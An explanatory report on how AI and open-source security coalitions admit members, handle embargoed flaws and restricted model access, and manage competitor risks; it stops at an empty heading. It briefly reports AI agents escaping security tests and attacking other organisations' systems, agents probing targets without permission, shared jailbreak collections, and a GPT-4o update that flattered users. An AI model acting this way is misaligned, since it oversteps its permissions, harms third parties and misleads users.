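# How open collaboration bodies vet members, and whether vetting prevents misuse of shared security tools

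## What security groups share, and what vetting is meant to stop

Competing software companies often build on the same code, much of it open source, so a flaw in that code puts all of them at risk. Companies, open-source foundations and, more recently, AI laboratories have therefore formed groups to share security tools, warnings about flaws that are not yet public, and access to AI models that can find such flaws. Almost everything these groups share would also help an attacker. For example, a program that finds exploitable flaws is a dual-use tool because it can be used both to defend a network and to break into it.

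Many groups respond with vetting, which means checking applicants before a group admits them or a provider gives them access. An organisation or person that passes becomes a member. Security groups also have contributors, who supply code or text, sometimes without joining, and users, who run what the group makes. How much a group gains by choosing its members carefully depends on what it shares, because it can keep control of only some things after sharing them.

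### Public code and guidance

The Coalition for Secure AI, an open project of the standards body OASIS, develops methods and tools for protecting AI systems. Its charter places source code and models under the Apache License 2.0, and documentation and data under CC-BY 4.0, which requires users to credit the author.

The *Apache License 2.0*, as listed in SPDX's standard catalogue of licences, gives any individual or legal entity a perpetual, worldwide, free and irrevocable right to copy the software, change it and pass it on. Its conditions mostly require anyone who redistributes the software to include the licence, keep the existing notices and mark the files they changed. A user who sues over patents in the software loses the patent licence that came with it. However, using the software to commit a crime, such as breaking into a hospital's computers, does not end any of the rights the licence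 gave, even if a court convicts the user.

Under the Open Source Initiative's *The Open Source Definition (Annotated)* (2006), an open source licence may not discriminate against any person, group or field of endeavour, so it cannot impose a test of character or purpose. Export law may still bind users, and the licence may remind them of that, but it may not include the restrictions in its own terms. The Open Source Initiative also says that a programmer cannot stop "evil people" from using a program: "Giving everyone freedom means giving evil people freedom, too."

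A group also could not get round this by giving the code to vetted members first, because the rights come with every copy. The Open Source Initiative explains that this rule is meant to stop anyone closing up software by indirect means such as a non-disclosure agreement. A member could lawfully publish its copy immediately. Membership offers a part in the group's work, which at the Coalition for Secure AI covered the supply chain behind AI models, preparing defenders for AI-assisted attacks, and governance. Other coalitions, including the Open Secure AI Alliance and Akrites, decide for themselves whom to admit, but those decisions do not affect who may use anything they publish under an open licence.

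### Confidential information: one flaw from discovery to publication

Suppose that on a Monday a researcher finds a flaw in Pixpack, an imaginary open-source library that unpacks image files for browsers, phones and Linux systems. Because of the flaw, a doctored picture can make any program that opens it with Pixpack run an attacker's commands. The researcher writes privately to the few volunteers who maintain Pixpack and attaches a proof-of-concept exploit, which is working code or data that shows how an attack could use the flaw. This exploit is a picture that starts the calculator on the victim's machine.

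This is the beginning of coordinated disclosure, the practice of reporting a flaw first to those who can fix it and publishing it once a fix is ready. It aims to reduce the attacker's advantage while the repair is under way, according to *The CERT Guide to CVD in a Nutshell*, a handbook from CERT/CC, a coordination centre for software flaws. The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF) sets out the practical steps for the maintainers in its *Guide to implementing a coordinated vulnerability disclosure process for open source projects*.

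By Wednesday they have acknowledged the report. They then agree an embargo with the researcher, a period in which everyone who knows of the flaw keeps it secret while the maintainers prepare a fix. Its length varies. According to OpenSSF, CERT/CC publishes 45 days after a report even if no fix exists, with a few exceptions, while Google allows 90 days, about the longest default in use. The maintainers write their patch in a private workspace because an attacker watching the public one could work out the flaw from the fix. They also reserve a CVE number, which identifies the flaw in a public catalogue that organisations use to check whether they are exposed.

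Two weeks later, again on a Wednesday, the patch works. Many Linux distributions include Pixpack, and if the maintainers warn them now, each can test the fix and have it ready on the day of publication. Each warning also means more people know about the flaw before it is public. The maintainers decide to write to distros, a private mailing list for the security contacts of operating-system distributions. Openwall's *Operating system distribution security contact lists* limits embargoes on the list to 14 days, with less than seven preferred. The maintainers set publication for the following Tuesday, partly because OpenSSF advises against releasing a fix just before a weekend, when few people are at work to install it. On Tuesday they release the new version and publish a description of the flaw.

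Vetting applied to the readers of Wednesday's message. It determined who would know about the Pixpack flaw during the six days when every user was still exposed. Nobody vetted the researcher, and doing so would have made little sense because the researcher already knew about the flaw. CERT/CC recommends presuming that a person who takes the trouble to report is benevolent.

The maintainers could have withheld that message from anyone they liked, but once they had sent it they could not take it back, and they depended on the list's rules and the members' good faith. Under the list's need-to-know condition, members of distros may share the information only with colleagues who must act on it. They may use it only to fix the flaw for their own users or, in rare extreme cases, to protect the distribution's most essential infrastructure. A leak occurs when restricted information or access passes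 to anyone not entitled to it, whether deliberately, carelessly or because the law requires it. Openwall requires a member that causes a leak to tell the reporter and the list urgently, investigate, and explain how it will prevent another. This notice gives the maintainers a chance to publish early, but it cannot make the flaw secret again.

Groups often mark such limits with the Traffic Light Protocol (TLP), a set of colour labels that state how far a recipient may pass information on. In FIRST's *Traffic Light Protocol (TLP)*, the labels have these meanings:

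| Label | Who may receive the information |
|---|---|
| RED | Only the individual recipients |
| AMBER | People in the recipient's organisation and its clients who need to know |
| AMBER+STRICT | People in the recipient's organisation who need to know |
| GREEN | The recipient's wider community, but not through public channels |
| CLEAR | Anyone |

The distros rule is tighter than AMBER+STRICT, because a member may not tell the rest of its own organisation or give customers an unexplained fix ahead of time. But a label is only an instruction, and it works on people who have agreed to follow it, which is one reason it matters who they are.

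Secrecy also carries risks. Each day the Pixpack embargo lasts, somebody else may find the flaw while users remain unaware of it. OpenSSF quotes Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for unknown flaws, which has reported leaks, slower patches and "inconsistent criteria for inclusion" as unintended results of embargoes. Once the fixed version of Pixpack is published, attackers can work out the flaw by comparing it with the old one, so users need to update quickly. OpenSSF thinks that withholding technical details helps for a few days at most. Under the Linux kernel's current documentation, people who report bugs should treat any they found with AI assistance as already public.

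### Hosted access to a restricted AI model

An AI company can let others use a model while keeping it on servers the company controls. Users send requests and get answers back. In a trusted access scheme, the company gives vetted users a more capable or less restricted model than the public gets. Anthropic did this with Claude Mythos Preview, a model that had found thousands of high-severity flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. It gave access to the launch partners of its Project Glasswing, for defensive work, and to more than 40 other organisations. Companies and security practitioners can apply through *Request Daybreak Access* to use OpenAI's most capable models for dual-use security work.

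Admission gives more control over a hosted model than over a mailing list, and the provider keeps that control after admitting a user. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) point out in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* that a provider can check who its customers are, monitor them for misuse, enforce its terms, and patch or withdraw the model. They give the example of OpenAI's April 2025 update to GPT-4o, which OpenAI reversed after outside evaluation found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI could not do the same with gpt-oss-120b, which it had released for download and which people were downloading more than 3 million times a month.

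The difference is in the weights, the numerical parameters a model uses to turn inputs into outputs. A model has open weights when its developer publishes them, so that anyone can download, run and alter it. Nobody can recall weights after release, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026). Developers often add filters to a hosted model to block harmful requests, but Casper and colleagues describe these as trivial to disable for a user who has the model itself. For vetting, a model with open weights is therefore like published code.

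Even with a hosted model, cutting off a user stops only future requests. An exploit the user obtained from the model last week is already on their own machine, and the provider cannot recall it, just as the Pixpack maintainers could not recall their message.

### Five routes to misuse

Shared security material can be misused in five ways: an outsider uses public tools; an attacker joins under false pretences; an honest member is careless or has its credentials stolen; a government compels a member to hand over what it has; or a rival uses its membership for commercial gain. Vetting applicants affects some of these routes much more than others.

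Vetting does not stop outsiders who use publicly available tools, because they never apply for membership. MITRE's *Tool*, an entry in a catalogue of attack techniques, covers attackers who buy, steal or download software that its makers never meant for harm. One of its examples is Cobalt Strike, a commercial program that security teams use to stage mock attacks. Its price and licence restrict access somewhat, but MITRE lists stolen licences and cracked trial versions among the ways attackers get around them. A provider can block this route for a dual-use AI model by keeping the model on its own servers, but only until a comparable one is free to download. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* estimated that the best open-weight models were less than a year behind the best closed ones.

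Vetting is meant to stop impostors. A check of identity, track record or references can expose an attacker who poses as a security firm, but how often it does so depends on what the applicant has to lie about. A real company with real employees and a bad purpose would have to lie only about the purpose, which is the hardest part to check. Daybreak applicants supply identification and describe their professional use of the model, but OpenAI states that it does not expect these measures to prevent all misuse and that it also relies on other safeguards.

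Carelessness and theft are harder to stop at admission. CERT/CC suggests that leaks may come from misunderstandings or mismatched expectations, and only rarely from malice. It adds that they become more likely with more parties and a longer embargo. Admitted members of Microsoft's advance-warning programme for security firms have leaked information. Vetting can turn away an applicant with visibly poor security, but it assesses applicants only when they apply, so it can't stop someone from stealing a member's password a year later. That requires controls that operate after admission. According to Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access*, individual members of OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber programme have had to sign in with a passkey tied to a physical device since 1 September 2026. Those who do not comply return to the ordinary level of access.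 OpenAI can enforce this because members must log in to its systems to use the model. A similar rule could protect a member's mailbox, but not a warning that someone has already copied from it.

An honest, careful member can still pass on what it knows if a government orders it to. TLP labels do not prevent this, since FIRST states that they are not intended to affect freedom-of-information or "sunshine" laws, which open official records and meetings to the public. A secret order would be worse for the group, because the member might not be allowed to mention it. Vetting could help in principle, because a group can find out where an applicant is based and which laws apply to it, and refuse everyone from a country whose laws it fears. But the group would then exclude defenders who had done nothing wrong, and the people who rely on their products would get fixes later.

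Of the kinds of misuse that involve members, vetting at entry is least suited to preventing misuse for commercial gain, because many of these groups are designed to include rivals. In March 2025 the member companies of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, signed a voluntary agreement to share information on weaknesses in AI models, threats against them and dangerous capabilities. The companies now sharing are Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) warns that sharing quickly loses its value if participants fear competitive disadvantage. The agreement therefore lets recipients use what they learn only for listed safety and security purposes. The distros list has a similar rule, which lets members use what they learn only to fix the flaw. Both rules govern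 what a member does with information it already holds. A company that has read about a weakness in a competitor's model can promise to keep that knowledge from its sales staff, but the competitor has little means of checking.

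## How AI security coalitions decide who may join

An organisation that wants to join an AI security coalition usually has to pay a fee, contribute work, or both. OpenSSF, which publishes nearly everything it makes, and Akrites, which handles flaws that nobody has fixed yet, both require this. Their requirements are similar partly because the Linux Foundation, a non-profit that runs open-source projects, hosts both. It also hosts the Agentic AI Foundation and, since September 2026, the Open Secure AI Alliance. The Frontier Model Forum requires much more of applicants.

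### Open bodies

Under OpenSSF's *The Open Source Security Foundation Charter* (2023), anyone may take part in the technical work, even if they don't belong to a member organisation, and working groups and software projects meet in public. A programmer who submits code must attach a Developer Certificate of Origin, a signed statement that they have the right to submit it. The certificate deals with copyright, so someone who had written a malicious patch could sign it truthfully.

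Membership is for organisations that want a say in how the foundation runs and spends its money. An applicant must already be a corporate member of the Linux Foundation. Each Premier member appoints a representative to the Governing Board. General members share between one and three seats, one for every ten members, so 25 of them would elect two representatives. Associate membership is open only to the Linux Foundation's own associate members, and the board may set further criteria for it. Contributors elect six of the nine people on the council that oversees the technical work, and they can vote without ever having paid a fee.

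A dishonest company would learn few secrets by joining, because the board's private meetings deal with budgets, policies and elections. But the company could call itself a member and have its logo displayed, which might make it look more respectable to another group that asked about its record.

The charter also requires members to encourage participation by any organisation that meets the requirements, regardless of competitive interests. The board may exclude an organisation only for reasons that are reasonable and that it applies to all members alike. These rules, which are in the charter's antitrust section, protect applicants from rivals on the board. They also make it harder to refuse an applicant on suspicion alone, because the board would need a criterion it was willing to apply to everyone.

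OpenSSF considers who owns its members when it counts votes. Companies under common control, which the charter defines as ownership of more than half the voting shares, can together cast at most two votes on the board. A member's subsidiaries share its rights without applying separately. A company that takes over substantially all of a member's business can also take over its membership if it accepts the charter and the Linux Foundation's policies. The charter does not require a new review of the buyer.

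For removing members, OpenSSF relies on the Linux Foundation's general policy on members' good standing. Members must also follow any other policy that the Linux Foundation's board or OpenSSF adopts with notice. The charter has no separate procedure for investigating a member that other members suspect of misusing what it learned. OpenSSF may never have needed one, because members learn so little that they could misuse.

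The Coalition for Secure AI is even more open. Its *OP Charter* contains no admission test, only an OASIS address for anyone who wants to take part. On its GitHub page, the coalition describes technical participation as "free and open to all developers" and funded by sponsoring organisations. Members choose what to contribute. The charter gives the example of Google, which may contribute parts of its Secure AI Framework or withhold them. A rival that joined would therefore see what Google had chosen to contribute, which it could also read without joining.

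The Agentic AI Foundation, launched in December 2025, develops shared standards for AI agents, which are programs that carry out tasks on a user's behalf. By 22 October 2026 it had 305 members, including 7 Gold, 33 Silver and 18 Associate members added in the previous quarter (Agentic AI Foundation, 2026). The new members included the Chinese technology companies Ant Group and Shanghai Droi Technology and a US government agency, the National Institute of Standards and Technology, so the foundation evidently does not reject applicants for being Chinese or American. This openness helps a standards body, because agents from different countries can work together only if their makers follow the same rules.

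Nvidia launched the Open Secure AI Alliance on 27 July 2026 to build and share open tools for protecting software and AI agents. Its launch statement, *Industry Leaders Unite in Open Secure AI Alliance*, invited governments, companies and researchers to register an interest in joining and set no conditions. SiliconANGLE's *Open Secure AI Alliance proposes SAFE guidelines as membership tops 120* (2026) reports that membership rose from roughly two dozen organisations to more than 120 in about a week, although Anthropic, OpenAI and Google stayed out. At that pace, the alliance is unlikely to have examined each applicant at length.

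On 2 September Nvidia handed the Open Secure AI Alliance over to the Linux Foundation. Virtualization & Cloud Review's *NVIDIA-Founded Open Secure AI Alliance Moves to Linux Foundation* reported that the move is meant to help competing vendors work together under neutral governance. The alliance's website still had no charter that month. Its home page, *AI security has to be built in the open*, described the alliance as open to industry, researchers and government partners, and linked to a Linux Foundation enrolment form. The page did not list admission criteria, fees or grounds for removing a member.

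Members' roles are clearer. They contribute tools, models or research, work on common standards, and help shape guidance for policymakers. Several of the tools are dual-use because they look for software flaws, which attackers could exploit and defenders could fix. NVIDIA's *AI Leaders Propose SAFE Guidelines for Cybersecurity Transparency* lists Capital One's open-source VulnHunter and a similar program from Visa.

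Since anyone can obtain these tools, a bad member could do more harm through what it contributes than through what it takes. SiliconANGLE quoted Frank Dickson, an analyst at the research firm IDC, asking how anyone would validate open-source contributions. He thought code signing, which attaches a cryptographic mark showing who released a piece of software, might help. But a dishonest company can sign its own harmful code. Nvidia also scans the instruction sets it publishes for agents, looking for risks such as prompt injection, in which hidden text hijacks an agent. This checks the contribution itself, so it works the same way whether the contributor is honest, dishonest or careless.

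### The Frontier Model Forum

The Frontier Model Forum has six members, all large AI developers. Its criteria as of June 2025, listed in *Membership*, require a company to show that it has the expertise and resources to develop frontier models (the most capable ones) or to deploy them at scale. The company must also have publicly acknowledged that such models pose risks to public safety and society, and published its guidelines for evaluating and reducing those risks. The Forum also wants evidence that the company reviews its models for safety throughout their life, that these reviews can delay or suspend a release, and that the company supports safety research, including evaluations by outsiders. Finally, the company must commit to taking part in the Forum's activities and to funding its safety work for at least three years.

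A front company would find the capability test very hard to pass, because pretending to run one of the world's leading AI models is much harder than renting an office or writing a safety policy. The requirement for a safety record comes closer to testing intentions than anything in the other bodies' published rules, but it covers only a company's public statements and the procedures it has set up. A company could meet it in full and still employ someone who sells a secret. The criteria include nothing about staff, ownership or nationality, about who judges the evidence, or about how the Forum would expel a member whose safety record got worse.

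Members of the Frontier Model Forum get access to material that the Forum does not publish. The Forum's *FMF Information Sharing* says that, under a March 2025 agreement, members may report weaknesses to each other, such as jailbreaks, which are inputs written to get round a model's safeguards. They may also name the people or groups who seem to be behind an attempt to break into a model or manipulate it, and warn each other that a model can help with biological weapons or offensive hacking.

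By February 2026 the members had used the agreement to exchange collections of jailbreaks and improved safety protocols, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *Progress Update*. The Forum also used the shared information to prepare guidance and test data for handling dual-use prompts in biology and cybersecurity. It said the exchange had helped companies make their models safer but gave no figures or specific cases, so its own statement is the main evidence that the exchange works. A collection of working jailbreaks would be valuable to an attacker, particularly if some of them worked on several companies' models.

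In the same update, the Forum announced a plan to try voluntary sharing with companies outside its membership, beginning with other frontier developers. The update set no conditions for these companies. The Forum could hold them to its full safety criteria or require only a signed agreement. Some of them presumably could not meet the criteria or would not want to, and the warnings may matter most for their models. Excluding these companies would protect the shared jailbreaks but leave the public exposed to weaknesses that the Forum's members already knew how to fix.

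### Akrites

Akrites collects reports of flaws in critical open-source software, many of which AI tools have found, and works with maintainers to repair them before publication. The Linux Foundation (2026) announced it on 25 June 2026 with founding members that included Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and Vodafone, and invited other organisations to take part if they contributed engineers or funding. By August, each member had to both lend one to ten engineers and pay a fee, according to Poireault (2026), in *Linux Foundation's Akrites to Go Live in September*. The fee and benefits depend on whether the organisation joins as an Associate, General or Premier member.

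Requiring applicants to contribute engineers screens them better than charging a fee. A criminal group might easily pay the fee, but it would struggle to supply people who could repair unfamiliar code while colleagues from other companies watched. The requirement probably keeps out applicants who lack the skills or won't do the work, but does much less to stop a well-funded state, whose intelligence service already employs such people.

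The open letter from Akrites' founders, *We All Depend on Open Source. We Will Defend It Together*, calls confidentiality "non-negotiable" and describes an undisclosed flaw in widely used software as in effect a weapon. It also states that every additional party holding an unpatched flaw raises the odds of a leak, which is slightly at odds with inviting any organisation that can help.

Akrites restricts who can see vulnerability reports, even among its members. Every report is initially labelled TLP:RED, and only the team assigned to the case can see it, according to The Decoder's *Linux Foundation and 20 tech giants launch Akrites to fix open-source flaws*. While a report has that label, engineers on the team may not share it even with their own employers. If Akrites follows this rule, joining does not by itself give a company access to unpatched flaws, and a Premier member knows no more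 about an open case than an Associate does.

The choice of people for each case team matters more than the choice of member companies. If the teams include engineers on loan, as seems likely, some will later return to companies that sell security products or run the affected software, and they may still remember what they read even if they obey the label. Neither the launch announcement nor the founders' letter mentions any check on these engineers, or any procedure for removing a member whose engineer leaked information.

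Akrites also learns of a flaw earlier than the distros mailing list does. Its process has four stages: intake, removing duplicates and validating reports, repair, and synchronised disclosure. Francis Perron, who directs its response team, confirmed these stages in a message to a public security mailing list and agreed that distros is involved only in the last one. Perron (2026) wrote in *Re: Some Changes to GNOME Security Tracking* that, by default, the team validates a finding and has a patch ready before any disclosure, although it tries to involve a project's maintainers early in work on the fix.

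If the Pixpack researcher had reported the flaw to Akrites, the case team would have known about it from the first Monday. Nobody had a fix then, so users would have had nothing to install if the details had leaked.

Akrites could hold many unpatched flaws for a long time. Its chief technology officer, Christopher Robinson, told Poireault that it had received thousands of reports within two months of its launch, though he estimated that 30 per cent were duplicates. Patching is also slow. Varun Badhwar, the chief executive of Endor Labs, a founding member, said in the Linux Foundation announcement that developers had patched fewer than 5 per cent of the thousands of open-source flaws validated in recent months.

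An attacker could break into that stock without joining. Robinson said that Akrites was building its platform on VINCE, which CERT/CC developed in 2020 for coordinating work on flaws, and was adding AI tools to spot duplicates and draft patches. Experts from member organisations were to test the platform by attacking it and audit its security before it began taking automated reports, which he expected in September. Vetting also plays a small part here, because auditors learn where a system's weaknesses are.

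Akrites may give early help to organizations that are not members. Its founders promised to coordinate with governments and to help operators of critical infrastructure protect their systems before attackers could exploit a flaw. Pat Opet, JPMorganChase's chief information security officer, wanted fixes to reach real systems before adversaries could turn a disclosure into an exploit. If that means giving a power company a fix before the flaw is published, the company would learn something about the flaw without being covered by the rules for admitting members. The launch documents do not describe how Akrites would choose such recipients.

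### SAFE: a proposal for confidential incident reports

In August 2026 members of the Open Secure AI Alliance proposed the Shared AI Findings Exchange (SAFE), which would bring confidential information into an otherwise open body. SAFE would collect reports of security incidents involving AI agents, look for recurring failures, and recommend ways to prevent them. Contributors from Cisco, CrowdStrike, Hugging Face, Nvidia and Red Hat wrote the first draft with other alliance members, and the Linux Foundation published it for comment on 4 August. The proposal followed incidents in which agents had escaped from security tests and reached other organisations' systems.

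According to Axios' *Tech companies propose tracking rogue AI agents* (2026), SAFE's draft invites AI developers, companies that deploy AI, cloud and tool providers, independent researchers and operators of critical infrastructure to join. Government agencies could attend as "non-controlling observers". Once admitted, members would have to report any case in which their AI system entered or exploited someone else's system without authorisation, breached confidential information, or kept probing a live target after its operator suspected that it had no permission. They would also have to report some near misses. A member would have to report an incident even if it had believed the target was a simulation.

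The draft would require a member to tell affected organisations about an incident as soon as possible. Cybersecurity Dive reported a 72-hour limit for warning customers of a credible exposure of their data. The member would also send SAFE a confidential first report within four business days, publish a preliminary account, where appropriate, within 30 days, and publish an update on repairs within 90 days.

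The evidence behind the report is more sensitive than the report itself. Members would have to preserve the instructions given to the agent, a record of what it did, and the permissions and credentials it held. Justin Boitano, a vice president at Nvidia, compared this record to an aircraft's flight recorder and told Axios that cybersecurity experts should have access to it after an accident. Those experts would see how a company's agents worked and failed, and some of the people best qualified to read the record work for the company's competitors.

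For SAFE, the most important vetting would be of the people who read reports. In its summary of the draft, *Proposing the SAFE Working Group* (2026), the Linux Foundation promised confidential reporting, independent governance that represents the whole field, and neutral operation, so that no single vendor or part of the industry would control the findings. The summary does not identify who would read the reports, and it includes no rule to keep a reporting company's evidence from its competitors. Neutral governance alone would not solve this, because a neutral board could still appoint an analyst with a commercial interest.

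Companies would also take a legal risk, because SAFE offers no safe harbour (a promise that what a company reports will not later count against it) and leaves existing legal and regulatory obligations in place. Nvidia's Julien Soriano told Axios that there had been very little pushback, but Nvidia helped to draft the proposal, and OpenAI and Anthropic, whose agents had caused the recent incidents, were outside the alliance. In September 2026 the alliance's website still listed SAFE as a request for comments, so it was not yet a working exchange.

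### What the admission tests examine

A fee shows that an applicant has money, but a company set up to deceive can also pay it. The payment may create a record of who paid, which could help an investigator later. The three-year commitment to the Frontier Model Forum and the loan of engineers to Akrites are harder to fake, because they take time and put an impostor's staff in contact with colleagues who might notice something odd.

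None of the published rules provides for a check on the individuals who will handle confidential material. The only one that mentions ownership is OpenSSF's limit on votes. OpenSSF's rule that subsidiaries share a member's rights does no harm where the work is public, but in a body that shared secrets, the same rule could give access to an office in a country whose laws the other members feared. Staff at the Linux Foundation or the Frontier Model Forum may make checks that they do not publicize, and a coalition of six well-known companies has little need to verify its members' identities.

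The gap matters most at Akrites, which holds material that an attacker could use immediately. The open bodies have few secrets, and the Frontier Model Forum admits only companies that everybody in the field already knows. Akrites invites a much wider range of organisations and takes in their engineers. The security of its material depends heavily on how it picks each case team and whether the team's members keep what they see confidential.

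| Body | Who may join | What it asks for | What a member receives | Published checks on intentions, ownership or staff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open Secure AI Alliance | Companies, researchers and government partners | Enrolment; its website gives no criteria or fees | A part in building open tools and shaping policy guidance | None on its website |
| Coalition for Secure AI | Any developer; organisations can be sponsors | Money from sponsors only | A part in work that the coalition publishes | None in its charter |
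| OpenSSF | Members of the Linux Foundation; technical work is open to anyone | Paid membership | Board seats or a vote for them, depending on tier, and use of the foundation's name | Ownership, but only to limit votes |
| Agentic AI Foundation | Organisations, in Gold, Silver and Associate tiers | Membership in one of the tiers | A say in standards for AI agents | None in its October 2026 announcement |
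| Frontier Model Forum | Companies that develop frontier models or deploy them at scale | Proof of competence, a safety record and at least three years' funding | Confidential information, under a signed agreement | Public statements and safety procedures; nothing on ownership or staff |
| Akrites | Organisations that contribute to open-source security | One to ten engineers and a fee | Benefits that depend on tier; only the assigned team sees a new report | None in its launch documents |

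## What competitors can gain inside a shared group

A company can pass an admission test honestly and still join mainly to gain an advantage over the other members. It may want to use their work without contributing, bend a shared standard towards its own products, learn what they are building, or keep a newcomer out of the market. Vetting does little against such a member, so groups rely on rules about how members behave after they join. In the United States, antitrust law also limits what competitors may tell each other and whom they may jointly exclude.

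### Using shared work without contributing

A company that expects others to build a free security tool anyway has good reason to keep its own engineers on its own products. If too many members think this way, nobody is left to maintain the tool.

Members of the Open Secure AI Alliance had no legally binding obligations at its launch, according to Bluewin's *Nvidia and Tech Giants Form AI Security Alliance*. A company could therefore lend its logo and contribute nothing. When a group's tools are published, the group loses only the work that the idle member might have done.

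Free-riding is a bigger problem where members exchange confidential warnings. Suppose a member of the Frontier Model Forum discovers a jailbreak that works on its own model and two competitors' models. Reporting it would take staff time and reveal a weakness to rivals, and the company would still receive everyone else's reports if it kept quiet.

The Frontier Model Forum and Akrites both require members to contribute. The groups can easily check whether a member has paid or sent an engineer, but they have a much harder time checking whether it reports the weaknesses it finds, because often nobody else knows about them. Outsiders can't tell from the Forum's statements whether some members take much more than they give.

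### Steering the group: Nvidia and the absent laboratories

If a shared standard matches what one company already sells, only its competitors have to change their products. A company with enough influence can also get a group to lobby for laws that suit it. People raised both worries about Nvidia's role in the Open Secure AI Alliance, which OpenAI, Anthropic and Google did not join.

In arguing for open tools, Nvidia cited a break-in earlier that month, when OpenAI agents escaped from a test and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Safeguards on several closed models blocked forensic work on the attack, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI, Google, and Anthropic absent from Nvidia-led Open Secure AI Alliance*. Hugging Face instead ran GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Beijing company Z.ai, on its own machines to analyse more than 17,000 of the agents' actions. The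 alliance argued that relying on a few closed providers creates single points of failure, and urged policymakers to treat open-weight models as defensive assets.

Nvidia also had a commercial reason to take this position. It sells the chips that AI models run on, and Bluewin noted that a more open and varied market could increase demand for them. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic sell access to closed models, so restrictions on open ones could help them compete. Both sides' security arguments fit their business interests, but that does not make either argument wrong.

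The three absent companies did not all have the same view of open weights. The Stack reported that Anthropic stayed out because its chief executive, Dario Amodei, was concerned that open-weight models could be weaponised. On the day of the launch, Amodei wrote in *Our position on open-weights models* (2026) that Anthropic had never advocated banning them, and he called those without dangerous capabilities a public good. But he did not endorse an open letter from Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, that opposed "premature restrictions" on them. The Indian Express' *Why Anthropic backs open-weight AI models* reported that Amodei doubted the letter's claim that broad access helps defenders more than attackers. He feared that a capable model could help someone weaponise a virus quickly, while a defence would take years.

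OpenAI and Google signed Huang's letter, so opposition to open weights is probably not why they stayed out of the alliance. Infosecurity Magazine's *NVIDIA’s Open Secure AI Alliance Is Missing Some Big Names* described the reasons for all three absences as unclear. It also quoted Kevin Kirkwood, chief information security officer at Exabeam, who thought the major frontier developers needed to take part. Otherwise, the alliance would be writing standards for agents without some of the companies whose agents most needed to follow those standards.

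Some commentators worried that one company largely directed the alliance, and called for a neutral host. Nvidia handed it to the Linux Foundation about five weeks after launch. OpenAI and Anthropic had still not joined by then, according to The Stack. A neutral host can stop one vendor from setting the technical direction, intellectual-property rules and terms of participation on its own, but it has less influence over who does the work. If Nvidia's engineers write most of the code, the tools may still suit Nvidia's chips best, and other members would need to test them on competing hardware to find out.

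The three absent laboratories work with Microsoft, an alliance member, in both Akrites and the Frontier Model Forum. They and Nvidia have also signed the Trump administration's AI accord. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* reported that officials met these four companies, Meta and SpaceX on 3 December 2026. The companies agreed to hire external auditors to monitor model safety by the end of the year. The laboratories' absence from the alliance therefore does not show that they generally refuse to cooperate on security, or even that they refuse to join a scheme that includes Nvidia.

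### Learning a rival's secrets

A security warning can reveal business plans. If a laboratory tells its competitors that a model it will release in March can be tricked into writing working exploits, they learn that the model exists, roughly how capable it is and when it will go on sale. One of them might bring forward its own launch, and it would be very hard to prove that the warning was the reason.

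The simplest safeguard is to limit what members share. In this case, a lawyer could remove the release date and keep the description of the trick. US antitrust agencies made a similar distinction in a 2014 statement on cybersecurity. According to Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust*, the statement covered technical information, such as signs of an attack and defensive measures, rather than prices, output, customers, costs or strategic plans. The article advises AI companies to define any collaboration narrowly and to keep making business decisions independently.

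Narrow limits on sharing can also exclude information useful for safety. OpenAI and Anthropic ran a joint safety evaluation in 2025 that covered only models they had already released. This protected their secrets, since each could have studied the other's public models anyway. But testing an unreleased model could reveal a danger before the public is exposed to it. The International Center for Law & Economics cites a Lawfare analysis suggesting that antitrust concerns may discourage companies from evaluating unreleased systems together. It is unclear how much those concerns mattered in 2025, because both companies also had commercial reasons to keep unfinished models private.

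Independent evaluators could examine such models without showing them to a competitor. In September 2026 Amodei proposed giving outside organisations that evaluate AI models, such as METR, ongoing employee-like access to laboratories' internal systems. Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements* describes this proposal and lists trade secrets among the legal risks that coordinating companies would have to manage. An evaluator working at several laboratories would learn secrets from all of them, so the laboratories would need rules on what its staff could disclose and where they could work next.

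No AI coalition appears to have publicly reported that a member exploited a competitor's secrets. This is only weak evidence that such exploitation doesn't happen, because a company can change its plans after reading a warning without copying anything.

### Shutting rivals out: sharing signs of distillation

In April 2026 OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were reported to be using the Frontier Model Forum to share signs that Chinese competitors were copying their models through distillation. In this method, a developer collects a strong model's answers to many questions and trains another model on them. The new model can reproduce many of the original's abilities at a much lower cost than building them from scratch.

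AI companies use distillation to make smaller versions of their own models, and they sometimes let outside developers use it for products that do not compete with theirs. According to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google unite to combat AI model copying in China*, the three companies were sharing information about distillation attempts that broke their terms of service so that they could detect and stop them and identify who was responsible. A copier blocked by one company can try another, so a pattern of requests that one company has spotted could help the next.

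The security case is that a copied model may lack the original's safeguards, such as those that stop it from helping someone make a deadly pathogen. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic, Nvidia and Big AI* reports that Amodei also argued that distillation partly defeats US chip export controls, because it lets Chinese companies build better models than their chips would ordinarily allow. He thought it could bring them within a few months of the best American models.

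The commercial argument for cooperating is that cheap copies of the laboratories' models take away customers. US officials have estimated that unauthorised distillation costs American laboratories billions of dollars in profit each year, according to a person familiar with their findings. OpenAI confirmed that it was sharing information and pointed to its memo to Congress, which accused the Chinese company DeepSeek of trying to "free-ride" on American laboratories' work.

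Both cases depend on how much copying takes place. In February 2026, Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of extracting its model's capabilities. China has denied such allegations, according to Outlook Business' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei Backs AI Safety Tests Over Blanket Ban*. The American companies could count suspicious bulk requests but had not shown how much of the Chinese laboratories' progress came from distillation. Without that evidence, outsiders cannot easily tell how much the exchange protects the public and how much it protects the companies' sales.

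The Chinese laboratories were not members of the Forum, but they stood to lose access to American models. Anthropic had already taken this step in 2025, when it blocked Chinese-controlled companies from using Claude. A company's own decision to cut off a user is easier to defend than an agreement among competitors to cut off a rival. The people who described the exchange to Hindustan Times said it remained limited because the companies were unsure what antitrust guidance allowed them to share.

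### Why refusing a competitor raises antitrust questions

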